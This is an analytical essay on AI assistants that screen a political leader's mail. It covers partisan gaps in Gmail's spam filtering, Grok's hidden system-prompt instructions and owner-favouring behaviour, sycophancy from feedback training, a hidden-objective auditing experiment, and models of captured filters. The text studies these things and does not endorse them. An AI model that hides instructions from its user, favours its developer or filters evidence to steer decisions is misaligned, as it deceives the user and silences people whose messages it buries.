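Every headline in these experiments had an accepted answer. The inspector's claim about mobile launchers is also true or false, but whether his letter is manipulative is partly a judgement, and trained readers agree only moderately on such judgements. Labelling the letter "manipulative" may also do more damage than labelling it "false". A leader who learns that one figure is wrong can still believe the rest of the letter, but if she thinks its author is manipulating her, she has a reason to doubt everything he writes, now and in later years. These studies measured labels on headlines, so they can't show how much extra doubt the label would cause.

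These studies also report averages over many people, whereas the prime minister is one person. When DeVerna and colleagues let people choose whether to see ChatGPT's checks, about half looked at nearly all of them (37 out of 40 on average), and the rest looked at 7 or 8. An average effect describes neither group well, so her advisers would have to find out which group she resembles. She would probably also pick her own assistant, as participants did in He and colleagues' second experiment, where 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

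The largest difference is time, since participants spent about twenty minutes with He and colleagues' chatbots. Over several years, the prime minister could learn which of the assistant's warnings to ignore, particularly on matters her officials can check within days, and wrong labels would then affect her less than they affected the participants. Officials who check the letters through the same assistant would help less. She would also get little such feedback on treaties, and each frightening letter that arrives as predicted would seem to give her another reason to trust the assistant. The effect of one label may fade within months, as the effect of a single AI conversation mostly did, but a filter would label every new letter the inspector sends.

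None of these studies tested a true summary that leaves something out, either. The study by He and colleagues came closest, by restricting each bot to one side's news outlets, but its participants could always see the headline and knew what the verdict was about. A prime minister who reads only a summary of the inspector's letter doesn't know that the summary left out the launchers, so she can't decide how much weight to give them.

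## Who has steered real filters, and was it deliberate?

In the example with 180 arguments, the lopsided filter blocked 2% of the arguments for signing and 22% of those against. Gmail's spam filter produced a much wider gap during the 2020 American election, when it sent 8% of Democratic campaign emails and 68% of Republican ones to the spam folder. Republicans have complained to two federal agencies and sued Google, but nobody has shown that anyone at the company wanted this result. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found a written instruction that shielded Musk from criticism. The instruction clearly favored Musk, but nobody seems to have measured how many answers it changed.

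### 318,108 campaign emails

In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) opened 102 new email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for emails from 236 candidates. They collected 318,108 messages between July and November 2020. In the 66 accounts they left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones as spam. Outlook marked most emails from both parties as spam, but more of the Democratic ones (95.8%) than the Republican ones (75.4%). Yahoo also flagged Democratic emails more often, by 14.2 percentage points. Each service treated its accounts very similarly, and the age, sex and ethnicity of their invented owners made no difference.

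Republicans may have written emails that looked more like spam. To check, the researchers estimated from each email's features how likely it was to come from a Republican. They paired Republican and Democratic emails with nearly the same estimate and threw out the rest. One set of pairs used ten surface features, such as length, readability, capital letters, links and images. Six other sets used the vocabulary of topics such as fundraising or voter mobilisation.

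Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every set. It narrowed most, by about 17 points, for emails about campaigns and events. Gmail had flagged almost all the Republican emails about Lindsey Graham and South Carolina, and Democrats had sent so few on these subjects that most of those Republican emails had no Democratic match.

Matching can only rule out explanations that the researchers could match on. They couldn't see a sender's reputation, meaning the email provider's record of how the sender has behaved and how recipients have reacted. All they knew about a sender was its server's address, which they left out of the matching because large marketing firms had sent over 80% of each side's emails, and they thought a filter was unlikely to penalise such firms. But a provider can also keep a record on the campaign's own domain, whichever firm's server it rents. So differences in wording and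 format probably don't explain the gap, but differences in how the campaigns built and used their mailing lists still might.

Gmail also tended to flag a larger share of a party's emails in weeks when that party sent more. The correlation was almost the same for both parties (0.45 for Democrats and 0.44 for Republicans).

The researchers used the remaining 36 accounts to see what happened when a user corrected the filter. In some Gmail accounts they moved everything from the inbox to the spam folder every five days, and in others they did the reverse.

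| Gmail accounts | Republican emails marked as spam | Democratic emails marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 67.6% | 8.2% |
| After moving inbox emails to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| After moving spam emails to the inbox | 5.34% | 0% |

A Gmail user who kept rescuing emails could therefore remove nearly all of the gap, although each row below the first is based on only four accounts. Opening and reading the emails changed almost nothing. In Outlook, even rescuing emails lowered spam rates by only 8.3 points for Republicans and 5 for Democrats.

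Iqbal and colleagues point out that people rarely open their spam folders, so most undecided voters would never make these corrections. Similarly, the prime minister could teach her assistant to stop blocking inspectors only by going through the blocked letters, and she got the assistant so that she wouldn't have to do that.

### Rules that never mention a party

The main innocent explanation is that Republican fundraisers broke the rules of bulk email more often. Krebs on Security (2025) describes evidence from spamtraps, addresses that belong to nobody and have never signed up for anything. A sender who writes to them has probably bought a list or collected addresses from the web. Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that monitors spamtraps, found that emails from the Republican fundraising platform WinRed hit them far more often than those from its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. On its graph,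 WinRed's hits rose nearly fourfold in the last week of July 2025. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs the blocklist SURBL, said his own data showed the same pattern and that he didn't care whether the emails were about politics or Viagra.

This is good evidence that WinRed's senders behaved badly in 2025, but it is weaker as an explanation of the 2020 results because it comes from five years later and concerns donation platforms instead of individual campaigns. A raw count of hits also rises with the number of emails sent, even if the mailing list is no worse. Dijkxhoorn had a stake in the dispute too, since Republicans were complaining about a warning that his list had helped trigger.

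Still, bad conduct by senders would explain how a filter with no information about party could treat the parties so differently. To use invented numbers, suppose that 60 of every 100 emails from one party go to people who don't want them, compared with 10 of every 100 from the other. A perfect filter would flag 60% and 10%, which is not far from what Gmail did. A filter that flagged 35% of each party's emails would look fair, but it would let through at least 25 unwanted emails from the first party and block at least 25 wanted ones from the second. We can't tell from the flag rates alone whether a filter is making mistakes, because we also need to know which emails people wanted. The accounts in the 2020 study had signed up for every candidate's emails, so none of the emails was unsolicited, but the accounts had no real owners who could want them or not.

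Senders' conduct doesn't explain everything, however. Outlook and Yahoo flagged Democratic emails more often than Republican ones, which they shouldn't have done if Republican emails were just worse. The three companies must have weighed the evidence differently, or learned from users who complained about different things. Large gaps can also appear within a party, as they did among three candidates for the Democratic nomination. The Markup (2020) followed one Gmail address for four months and found that 63% of Pete Buttigieg's emails reached the primary inbox, while over 90% of Bernie Sanders's and Amy Klobuchar's went to the promotions tab.

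Iqbal and colleagues saw no reason to believe that the companies had created the gaps deliberately. They suggested that the filters may have learned from voters who marked certain campaigns' emails as spam. According to Courthouse News, Google's lawyer later said in court that users determine what counts as spam through what they flag. A Google spokesperson had said that political affiliation has "absolutely no bearing" on how Gmail classifies mail, according to Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022). Even if that is true, the gap could still be political in origin, because a filter can learn users' political preferences from the emails they flag without being given party labels.

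### What the complaints established

Republican committees first took the study to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), claiming that Gmail's filter amounted to an illegal corporate donation to Democrats. Google (2022) responded by quoting a lead author of the study, who said that people were mischaracterising it. The commissioners voted 6–0 to find no reason to believe Google had broken the law, as the FEC's *MUR #7991* records. The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* argued that Google had credibly described a politically neutral filter with a commercial purpose. Under the law, a contribution must be made to influence an election, so even a filter that favoured Democrats wouldn't necessarily qualify, as ABC 17 News reported. The commission neither accepted nor rejected the claim that Gmail's filter favoured Democrats.

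In October 2022, the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google, alleging that from February to September it had diverted the RNC's emails to spam for a short period each month, around the time when the RNC usually raised the most money. The district judge called the inference of political hostility "pure speculation" (quoted in Goldman, 2023, *Section 230 Protects Gmail's Spam Filter*). But according to Reason, he also thought it was "a close case".

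The RNC then added that the diversions had stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more emails than before. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, recounts this claim and says the evidence of partisan bias in the filter was never credible. The timing seems suggestive, but it has several possible explanations. Google might have stopped doing something deliberate, the lawsuit might have led its engineers to find an honest mistake, or the RNC's sending habits might have changed.

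In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in Google's favour on 16 January 2026 without saying which of these was right. It held that the RNC had no claim under California's anti-discrimination law because Google provides filtering to its users, and the RNC had neither used Gmail nor tried to. The judges also worried that a duty of care towards senders would discourage useful filtering. The ruling isn't a precedent and applies Californian law, but the inspector might find himself in a similar position. If the assistant buries his letter, he is the person most likely to suspect it, but he isn't the assistant's customer.

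While the appeal was pending, the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory ran something close to a paired test, according to Townhall, a conservative outlet. The firm sent emails that were identical except for the donation link. The version with a WinRed link went to spam with a warning, and the version with an ActBlue link reached the inbox.

This is much better evidence of unequal treatment than a gap in how two parties' real emails are filtered, because the messages differed only in the link. But it doesn't show a motive. The link could matter because of whom it funds or how its owner has behaved.

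On 28 August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering might be an unfair or deceptive practice and could lead to an investigation. His letter (FTC, 2025) relies on press reports and public comments and contains no measurements of its own. Ferguson added that the known political preferences of Google's employees made the reports more believable. The district judge had called roughly the same inference speculation, though a regulator deciding whether to ask questions needs less evidence than a court does.

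In its reply, Google gave at least part of the missing cause. Le Mahieu reports in *Google Promises Change After 'Abuse List' Labeled GOP Emails 'Dangerous'* that SURBL had put the fundraising organisation on its list of abusive senders, and that this listing "combined with other signals" had triggered the warning. Google said it had stopped using the list, which was one of hundreds of signals. So an outside supplier in the Netherlands had influenced which American fundraising emails carried a warning, probably for ordinary technical reasons and without most recipients having heard of it.

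Evidence since then is mixed, and mostly comes from people who have taken a side in the dispute. A Republican group tested more than 12,000 emails and found that 64% of Democratic emails reached inboxes, compared with 46% of Republican ones, according to Townhall (2026). *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026), a conservative commentary in The Blaze, describes a study by researchers at the universities of Iowa and Alabama. They estimate that Republicans lost $117 million in donations during two periods of heavy filtering in 2025, and report that inbox placement returned to normal after Google dropped the blocklist. If both results are right, either the blocklist was only part of the cause or "normal" already included a gap of 18 points. Google disputes the study's methods, and even the commentary states that the study doesn't establish political bias as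 the cause.

In August 2026, Google announced a programme that makes it easier for campaigns to bypass the spam filter from 8 September. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) explains that senders must register their domains and keep the share of emails that users mark as spam below 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. A Democratic strategist said Google was giving in to a false story about bias. A Republican strategist said her party might now find out whether its email campaigns had simply been badly run.

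Whoever is right about motives, the rules now let more campaign email through after years of organised complaint. The arms manufacturers could similarly accuse the prime minister's assistant of bias until its developer gave them an exemption, but the inspector has nobody to complain for him. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* seems right to argue that a few companies' unaccountable power over political messages would be a problem even if senders' conduct explained the whole gap.

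### An instruction about the owner

On 23 February 2025, people turned on a setting that displayed Grok's reasoning and asked it who spreads the most misinformation on X, which Elon Musk owns. In the reasoning, they found a reference to an instruction in Grok's system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. The instruction was to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation.

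Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied on X that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. Babuschkin also said that xAI deliberately let people see its system prompts.

Unlike anything in the Gmail dispute, this instruction sorted sources by their conclusions. It would have excluded a report critical of Musk and allowed one that praised him, regardless of how carefully either was documented. The equivalent for the treaty would be a line telling the assistant to ignore all sources that mention gaps in the annex, and the direction of its bias would be clear without comparing error rates.

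The story of the lone employee comes only from xAI, which had an obvious reason to prefer it. Even if it is true, it isn't very reassuring, because it means one person could change what a widely used chatbot said about the company's owner without anyone else checking. Within three months, in May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed another unauthorised change to the prompt. It then began publishing its prompts and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review.

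Users caught the February change quickly because many of them asked the same obvious question and could see the model's reasoning. The prime minister's assistant might have only one user. She would have to think to ask it whether it had instructions about missile inspectors, and it would have to answer honestly.

In July 2025, xAI itself added an instruction to Grok's published prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, followed by "No need to repeat this to the user." Musk had complained in June that Grok was parroting the established media. xAI also used the prompt to encourage politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness, but later mostly blamed a separate software change that had brought back some old instructions for 16 hours,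 so it is hard to say how much any one line contributed.

The instruction about the media is more relevant to filters than the scandal that followed. It is close to evidential preemption, except that the warning goes to the assistant instead of the reader. The instruction is defensible because media opinions often are biased, but so are the opinions of companies, politicians and people who post on X, and it named only the media. A similar line about former officials would lower the assistant's trust in the inspector's letter before it had read it. If the assistant didn't tell the prime minister about the line, she couldn't correct for it as she could for a known error rate.

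### What users and governments can change

AI models can learn from their users much as Gmail's filter does. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering and agreeable that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A filter trained on a leader's approval might likewise learn to pass the letters she enjoys. If many politicians used the same assistant, treaty supporters among them could flag every critical letter, and the filter might learn to block such letters for everyone. This coordinated attack is hypothetical, but it would work through the same ordinary feedback that changed Gmail's behaviour in the experiment.

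Governments can use pressure or direct orders. The FTC used pressure, and Google told the agency in September 2025 that it had dropped the blocklist, explaining that its own protections worked well enough without it. China uses orders, and its rules for public generative AI services have required them to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. An American agency isn't a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, and the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the rules and how much from the text the models learned from. But a prime minister negotiating with a rival should probably care which government can give orders to her assistant's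 developer.

### Slants that nobody wrote down

In July 2025, users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its opinion on contested subjects, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it search X for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, knowing that xAI had built it, had looked for what the company or Musk had said. By this account, nobody had instructed Grok to adopt its owner's views. xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of the company or Musk. A filter could similarly look up its developer's position on the treaty before deciding whether a letter was reasonable.

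In 2025, Esben Kran and colleagues published DarkBench, a set of 660 test prompts that includes questions testing whether a model favours its developer's products. They concluded that some developers had explicitly designed their models to do this. The favouritism is measurable, but the conclusion about design goes too far, for the same reason as the charge against Gmail. A model might also favour its developer's products because its training data contained a lot of the company's marketing.

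To measure political slant, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans in 2025 to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left, and Republicans and Democrats both perceived a lean. The study measured how readers perceived answers, not how a model would sort letters. A model might write left-leaning answers and still treat both sides' letters equally, or write balanced answers and favor one side's letters.

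A paired test comes closer to what a filter does. In November 2025, Anthropic gave several models pairs of requests that differed only in political side, and used its own model to grade how evenly they responded. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models scored 94% and 95%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Developers have since replaced these models, and Anthropic was grading its own models along with its competitors'. Even a model that handles ordinary left–right disputes as evenly as Grok 4 did can have a blind spot about one man. A general test of political balance is unlikely to find such a narrow bias, so a test of the prime minister's assistant would have to include missile inspections.

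### Loyalties that someone hides

A developer, an employee or an intruder could also train a model to serve someone else's interests while it appears to serve its user. Such a concealed loyalty would be deliberate, unlike the slants above, and it would not be written in text that someone could find, as the Grok instructions were. There doesn't seem to be a publicly confirmed case in any deployed assistant.

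A 2025 experiment gives some evidence of how hard it would be to find a hidden loyalty in an assistant. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The fourth team failed. It could only talk to the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data. The objective wasn't loyalty to a person, and one team's failure is weak evidence about how often such an audit would miss something. But a prime minister who buys an assistant from a company would normally have the same access as the fourth team.

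## Is a political leader safer with such a filter or without one?

Several heads of government already use AI in their work, where a hidden loyalty in an assistant would do more damage than almost anywhere else. Most of their known uses are less ambitious than screening for manipulation.

### What leaders use AI for

The United Arab Emirates has the most formal arrangement. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*, an AI system would join the cabinet and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies as an advisory member in January 2026, and would analyse decisions there in real time. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes it as a member of those boards.

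Other leaders mostly ask chatbots questions. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his view on whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. His office said he had used it to check legal facts, not to make decisions (The Korea Times, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, 2026). An opposition lawmaker accused him of wording the question to get the answer he wanted. Before taking office, Lee had said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis (The Business Times, *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said in an interview that he uses AI for many purposes but doesn't hand decisions to it (reported in Mail.ru's *Макрон признался, что регулярно пользуется ИИ-инструментами*).

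Donald Trump told reporters that he uses AI but wouldn't say how. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Time magazine account, based on unnamed officials, in which Trump spent hours questioning Grok during a visit by Elon Musk in December 2025. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. Democratic lawmakers have questioned Trump's reliance on a privately controlled chatbot in foreign policy and warned that its answers could be inaccurate or manipulated, according to Digital Journal's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

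Britain's technology secretary and AI minister don't use chatbots for ministerial business, although a previous technology secretary asked ChatGPT for policy advice, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Their officials do use AI to sort submissions from the public, and a tool called Consult helped them analyse over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. In November 2026 an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked ChatGPT to make a draft speech more "emotive", according to The Straits Times' *PM’s speeches are mostly all his own work, says UK government*. Downing Street said the final version used none of the suggestions.

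None of these reports describes a filter against manipulation, and no head of government seems to have said publicly that they use one. An office with one might keep quiet, since announcing it would help attackers prepare for it. Consult and the tools that summarise ministers' papers come closest, because they also stand between a politician and what people wrote.

### Why a leader's filter might be riskier

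Someone who wanted to change an election result by biasing people's assistants would have to reach a great many voters, but he could change the fate of the missile treaty by reaching only the prime minister. A captured filter in her office therefore offers far more influence than one in an ordinary household, and people will probably try harder to capture it.

A leader would also find it harder to notice manipulation by her filter, because she gets little feedback on her largest decisions and that feedback can easily mislead her. After American forces seized Maduro, celebrations broke out, as Grok had predicted, and Trump reportedly thought the chatbot was ingenious. But a correct guess about crowds shows little about how well Grok handles other questions, or whether seizing Maduro was wise. Leaders often have to judge their advisers on this kind of evidence.

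Secrecy removes most of the outside checks that exposed the slants in Gmail and Grok. Nobody outside the prime minister's office can send test letters about classified missile sites and see which ones reach her desk.

Developers also have interests of their own in what governments decide, most obviously when a government decides about AI.

### A letter about the assistant's maker

Suppose the prime minister is considering a bill that would require AI companies to get a licence before they train their largest models. Parliament votes on Thursday. On Monday, she gets a message from an engineer who has just resigned from one of these companies, the one that makes her AI assistant. He says that the company's newest model failed two safety tests, that managers hid the results, and that people will die if she drops the licence requirement.

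The letter contains several of the cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted, including fear, urgency and an attack on a group of people. But the deadline is real, and if the tests did fail, fear is reasonable. The engineer might be honest, or he might be angry about his bonus, or a rival company might be paying him. The assistant can check that he worked at the company he accuses, but the best evidence about the tests is in that company's files.

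Most governments would expect a human adviser with shares in the company to declare them and leave the room. The assistant can't easily do that, because it has already read and sorted the letter by the time anyone knows what the letter is about.

The company wouldn't have to order anything improper. Suppose 100 people write in favour of the licence, and a neutral judge's estimates of the chance that each letter is manipulative are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The assistant blocks anything it rates above 50%. If its training makes it rate letters from critics of AI companies ten points higher than the judge would, it will block about ten extra letters, those the judge would have rated between 40% and 50%. The company could plausibly defend each of these blocks because each letter is a close call.

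A developer that foresaw this problem might train the assistant to give the company's critics the benefit of the doubt. A ten-point bias in their favour would let through about ten letters that are more likely manipulative than not, perhaps from a competitor that expects the licence to hurt it less. Favouring critics doesn't avoid the conflict, because the prime minister needs an accurate judgement of the letter.

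Competition between developers helps less here than it does with the treaty, because most AI companies have a similar, though not identical, interest in how strict a licensing law is. A large company, for example, might welcome a licence that small rivals can't afford. New America's *Alexa, What Is a Conflict of Interest?* (2019) argues something similar about home assistants that both provide companionship and sell products. Even fierce competition between financial firms that combine advice with sales doesn't remove the conflict of interest within each firm.

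### Somebody already chooses what she reads

The prime minister can't read several thousand messages herself, so if an assistant doesn't pick the twenty she sees, a private secretary does. He has views on the treaty, a career to protect and friends in the party, and he too may leave out the launchers when he summarises the inspector's letter in one line. She is therefore choosing between two selectors, and there are no published error rates for the secretary.

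In one respect the machine is easier to check. Officials could run a paired test on it with 1,000 pairs of letters. They couldn't do that with a private secretary, who would notice by the third pair. (A model may also recognise that it is taking a test.)

A leader's power makes her filter worth capturing, but it also makes her worth manipulating directly, and a foreign intelligence service can spend months working on her alone. AI models already shift attitudes more than skilled human persuaders do, at least for a while, so the risk of going without protection will probably grow.

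Unlike most users, the leader has other sources. Her ambassador calls her, her intelligence service can trace the invented institute, and the opposition will read the inspector's complaint aloud in parliament. These sources protect her only if they don't depend on the same assistant. *AI doing British politicians' jobs*, an article in which the Russian state outlet RT relays the Daily Mail, reports that in January 2024 a British minister, Alex Burghart, described an "AI red box" that summarised his papers. He said that he and his private office still read the full reports, and that another minister and a senior civil servant used the same system. If all three had stopped reading the originals, one omission in a summary would have misled them all.

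Governments can also set terms, such as seeing every standing instruction or running the model on their own computers. But suppliers set terms too. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Whichever side was right, a developer's values limited what a very powerful customer could do with its product. The Pentagon could at least see those limits, because Anthropic had stated them. The ten-point suspicion of people who criticise AI companies wouldn't appear in any contract, and a small country might have no other supplier.

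### What courts keep from juries

Withholding evidence from someone to protect her judgement can be legitimate, and American courts do it routinely. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead or prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. A photograph of a victim's injuries, for example, might show little about who caused them but make jurors angry enough to convict whoever is on trial.

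The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended this practice in 1991 and called it epistemic paternalism. As Jackson explains in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Goldman held that someone who controls the evidence may withhold some of it if that makes the other person more likely to believe the truth. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, quotes Goldman's comparison with parents who keep dangerous toys from their children. Pritchard would count benefits besides true beliefs. A prime minister who correctly believes that the annex is flawed, but can't explain why, would do badly in the negotiations.

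Goldman also required grounds for thinking that whoever withholds the evidence is an expert. Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, thinks this is the wrong condition, because answering the open questions in a field differs from knowing when to interfere with someone's inquiry. Croce also discusses two other conditions, which the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij proposed: the available evidence must make it highly likely that the interference will leave everyone affected better off than the alternatives would, and any other reasons that bear on the interference, such as moral ones, must not count against it.

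A filter could meet the first condition for forged identities, because officials can check afterwards whether it was right. Meeting it for the inspector's letter would be very hard, because somebody would need a record of treaty decisions that leaders made with and without frightening letters, and agreement on which decisions were correct. The condition about other reasons is a problem for the engineer's letter, since the developer would profit if the prime minister never read it.

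The analogy with juries is also weak in other ways. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, accepts excluding evidence in trials, where the question is fixed in advance, but points out that most inquiries change along the way. The prime minister may start by asking whether inspections work and, after reading about the launchers, ask whether the treaty covers the right weapons. A filter built around her first question might have removed the letter that would have led her to the second. Simpson also expects that once an apparatus for controlling information exists, people who want to abuse it will try to take it over. In court, lawyers for both sides normally know what the judge has excluded and can argue about it and appeal, whereas the inspector doesn't know that anything has happened to his letter.

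A defender could reply that the prime minister asked for the filter, whereas jurors have no say, and that paternalism requires a lack of consent. Jackson points out that we have to ask exactly what a person consented to. She agreed to have the assistant screen out manipulation, but probably not to a rule that treats a former official's fear as a sign of manipulation.

### How likely can capture be?

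So the filter might protect her or steer her, and whether she should accept it depends on the odds. Call a decision corrupted if manipulation changes its outcome, whether the manipulation comes from an attacker or from the filter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that attackers corrupt 10% of her decisions if she has no filter and 2% if she has an honest one, and that a captured filter corrupts 60%. If the chance of capture is $c$, the filter helps when

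$$2(1-c) + 60c < 10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c < \frac{10-2}{60-2} = \frac{8}{58} \approx 14\%$$

An honest filter makes the leader 8 points safer, but a captured one makes her 50 points less safe, so she needs to be fairly confident that the filter is honest. The table shows the results for different inputs.

| Case | No filter | Honest filter | Captured filter | Filter helps if the chance of capture is below |
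|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 10% | 2% | 60% | 14% |
| Weak attackers | 3% | 0.6% | 60% | 4% |
| Strong attackers | 30% | 6% | 60% | 44% |
| Filter misses most attacks | 10% | 7% | 60% | 6% |
| She discovers the capture a quarter of the way through her term | 10% | 2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| Captured filter interferes rarely | 10% | 2% | 15% | 62% |

In the fifth row, she switches the filter off once she discovers it has been captured, and goes back to 10%. Being able to notice a captured filter reasonably early strengthens the case for having one nearly as much as facing attackers three times as strong does.

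Good advisers make the leader safer overall, but they don't necessarily make the filter a better bet. If her ambassador and officials catch half of all corrupted decisions, whatever the source, the three rates drop to 5%, 1% and 30%, and the break-even chance is still 4/29, or about 14%. Advisers strengthen the case for the filter only if they catch a larger share of the decisions corrupted by a captured filter than of those corrupted by attackers.

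A captured filter might also be honest on everything except AI policy. Suppose AI policy makes up 5% of her decisions and the filter corrupts 60% of those. Overall, it corrupts 4.9% of her decisions. If all decisions matter equally, she is better off with the filter than without one, even if it is certain to be captured in this way. But if each decision about AI matters 20 times as much as a decision on another topic, the weighted figure is 32%, and the filter helps only if the chance of such a capture is below 27%.

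She could instead use the filter for everything except AI policy. Weighted the same way, attackers and filter together would then corrupt about 6%, compared with 10% without a filter, even if the filter were certain to be captured on that subject. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) supports this kind of arrangement, arguing that handing over some types of problem can be rational when an AI's values are only moderately well aligned with one's own, whereas handing over everything requires nearly perfect alignment. The prime minister would have difficulty drawing the boundary, however, because energy prices, copyright, export controls and the missile treaty could all affect an AI company.

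Nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a filter has been captured. The Gmail and Grok cases suggest that slanted filters aren't rare, but neither filter came close to corrupting 60% of anybody's decisions. An audit could lower the leader's estimate for her own filter. Suppose she starts at 30%, and the audit catches three out of four captured filters and never fails an uncaptured one. If her filter passes, her estimate drops to about 10%, which is below the 14% threshold in the first example but above the 4% threshold for weak attackers.

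### How much to let the assistant decide

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies which facts to give an AI, a choice with more options than on or off. In the model, a designer knows what share of patients needs a risky treatment, but not which patients. He gives the AI some facts about them, and it reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment. He then treats every group in which at least half of the patients seem to need it. Each correct treatment earns 1 point, each wrong one loses 1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The AI's goal is either to help him or to produce the worst possible result. A hostile AI can lie, but its report has to fit what he already knows, or he would catch it.

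The model also applies to a filter if we replace "treat" with "block". Suppose the prime minister's office knows from past checks that 200 of every 1,000 messages are manipulative. If it lets the assistant sort messages by a feature that 200 of them share, the result could range from +200 points, if a helpful assistant blocks all the manipulative messages, to −200, if a hostile one blocks 200 honest messages. If only 50 messages have the feature, the range shrinks to between +50 and −50. Even a hostile assistant couldn't persuade the office to block the other 950, because at most 200 of those can be manipulative.

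As the office lets the assistant influence more messages, the best case improves exactly as fast as the worst case gets worse. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the designer should therefore give the AI full scope if he thinks it is more likely to be helpful than hostile, and no scope otherwise. The break-even chance that the AI is hostile is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. In the earlier calculation, with a gain of 8 and a loss of 50, it was 14%. Here the gain and loss are equal, so it is 50%.

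The tradeoff gets worse when manipulation is common. If 400 of the 1,000 messages are manipulative, and the assistant may sort by a feature that exactly those 400 share, a hostile assistant can report that none of the 400 is manipulative and that two-thirds of the other 600 are, which fits the known total of 400. The office then blocks 600 honest messages and passes every manipulative one, so the assistant's effect ranges from +400 to −600. By their results, the office should give the assistant full scope only if the chance that it is hostile is below a third. If the chance is between a third and a half, the office should let it influence just under 200 messages, and if the chance is above a half, none. A treaty fight probably raises the share of manipulative mail, so the prime minister would need a filter most when a hostile one could do the most harm.

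Fudenberg and Liang also consider a designer who can limit how informative the facts are. If no more than a third of patients need treatment and the designer has middling trust in the AI, he should choose facts that identify patients who definitely need treatment but don't distinguish among the rest. For the filter, this would roughly mean letting the assistant block a letter when it can show that the sender doesn't exist, but not letting it sort the remaining letters by how manipulative they seem.

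But the office would have to know the true share of manipulative messages, and trained readers agree only moderately on which messages are manipulative. The less accurately the office knows that share, the more a hostile assistant can lie. The hostile AI in the model is also cruder than a captured filter would be. A developer that only wants the treaty signed might run an excellent filter for years and wrongly block only four letters.

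### Fifty governments with one filter

In the example so far, the prime minister has her own filter, but governments often buy the same products. Within the Emirati government, a single system already advises the cabinet and every federal board, though it is not a filter.

Suppose fifty governments use filters, with the rates from the first example and a 10% chance of capture. If each government has a separate filter, about five filters will be captured. If all fifty share one, there is a 10% chance that they all have a captured filter and a 90% chance that none does. In both cases, the next decision will be corrupted in an average of 3.9 governments. Sharing a filter therefore doesn't change the break-even chance for an individual leader.

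Sharing a filter does make a difference if simultaneous mistakes are worse than scattered ones. When five governments go wrong, the other forty-five can warn them, refuse to follow or help repair the damage. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number that go wrong together, so that ten do a hundred times as much damage as one. Then fifty governments without filters suffer an average of 29.5 units of damage, fifty with separate filters suffer 18.8, and fifty with a shared filter suffer 93. Separate filters help if the chance of capture is below 14%, but a shared one helps only if it is below 3%.

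This calculation assumes that attackers fool each government independently. If a single campaign would fool either all fifty governments or none, governments without filters would also fail together, and the break-even chance for a shared filter returns to 14%. Real campaigns probably fall between these two cases.

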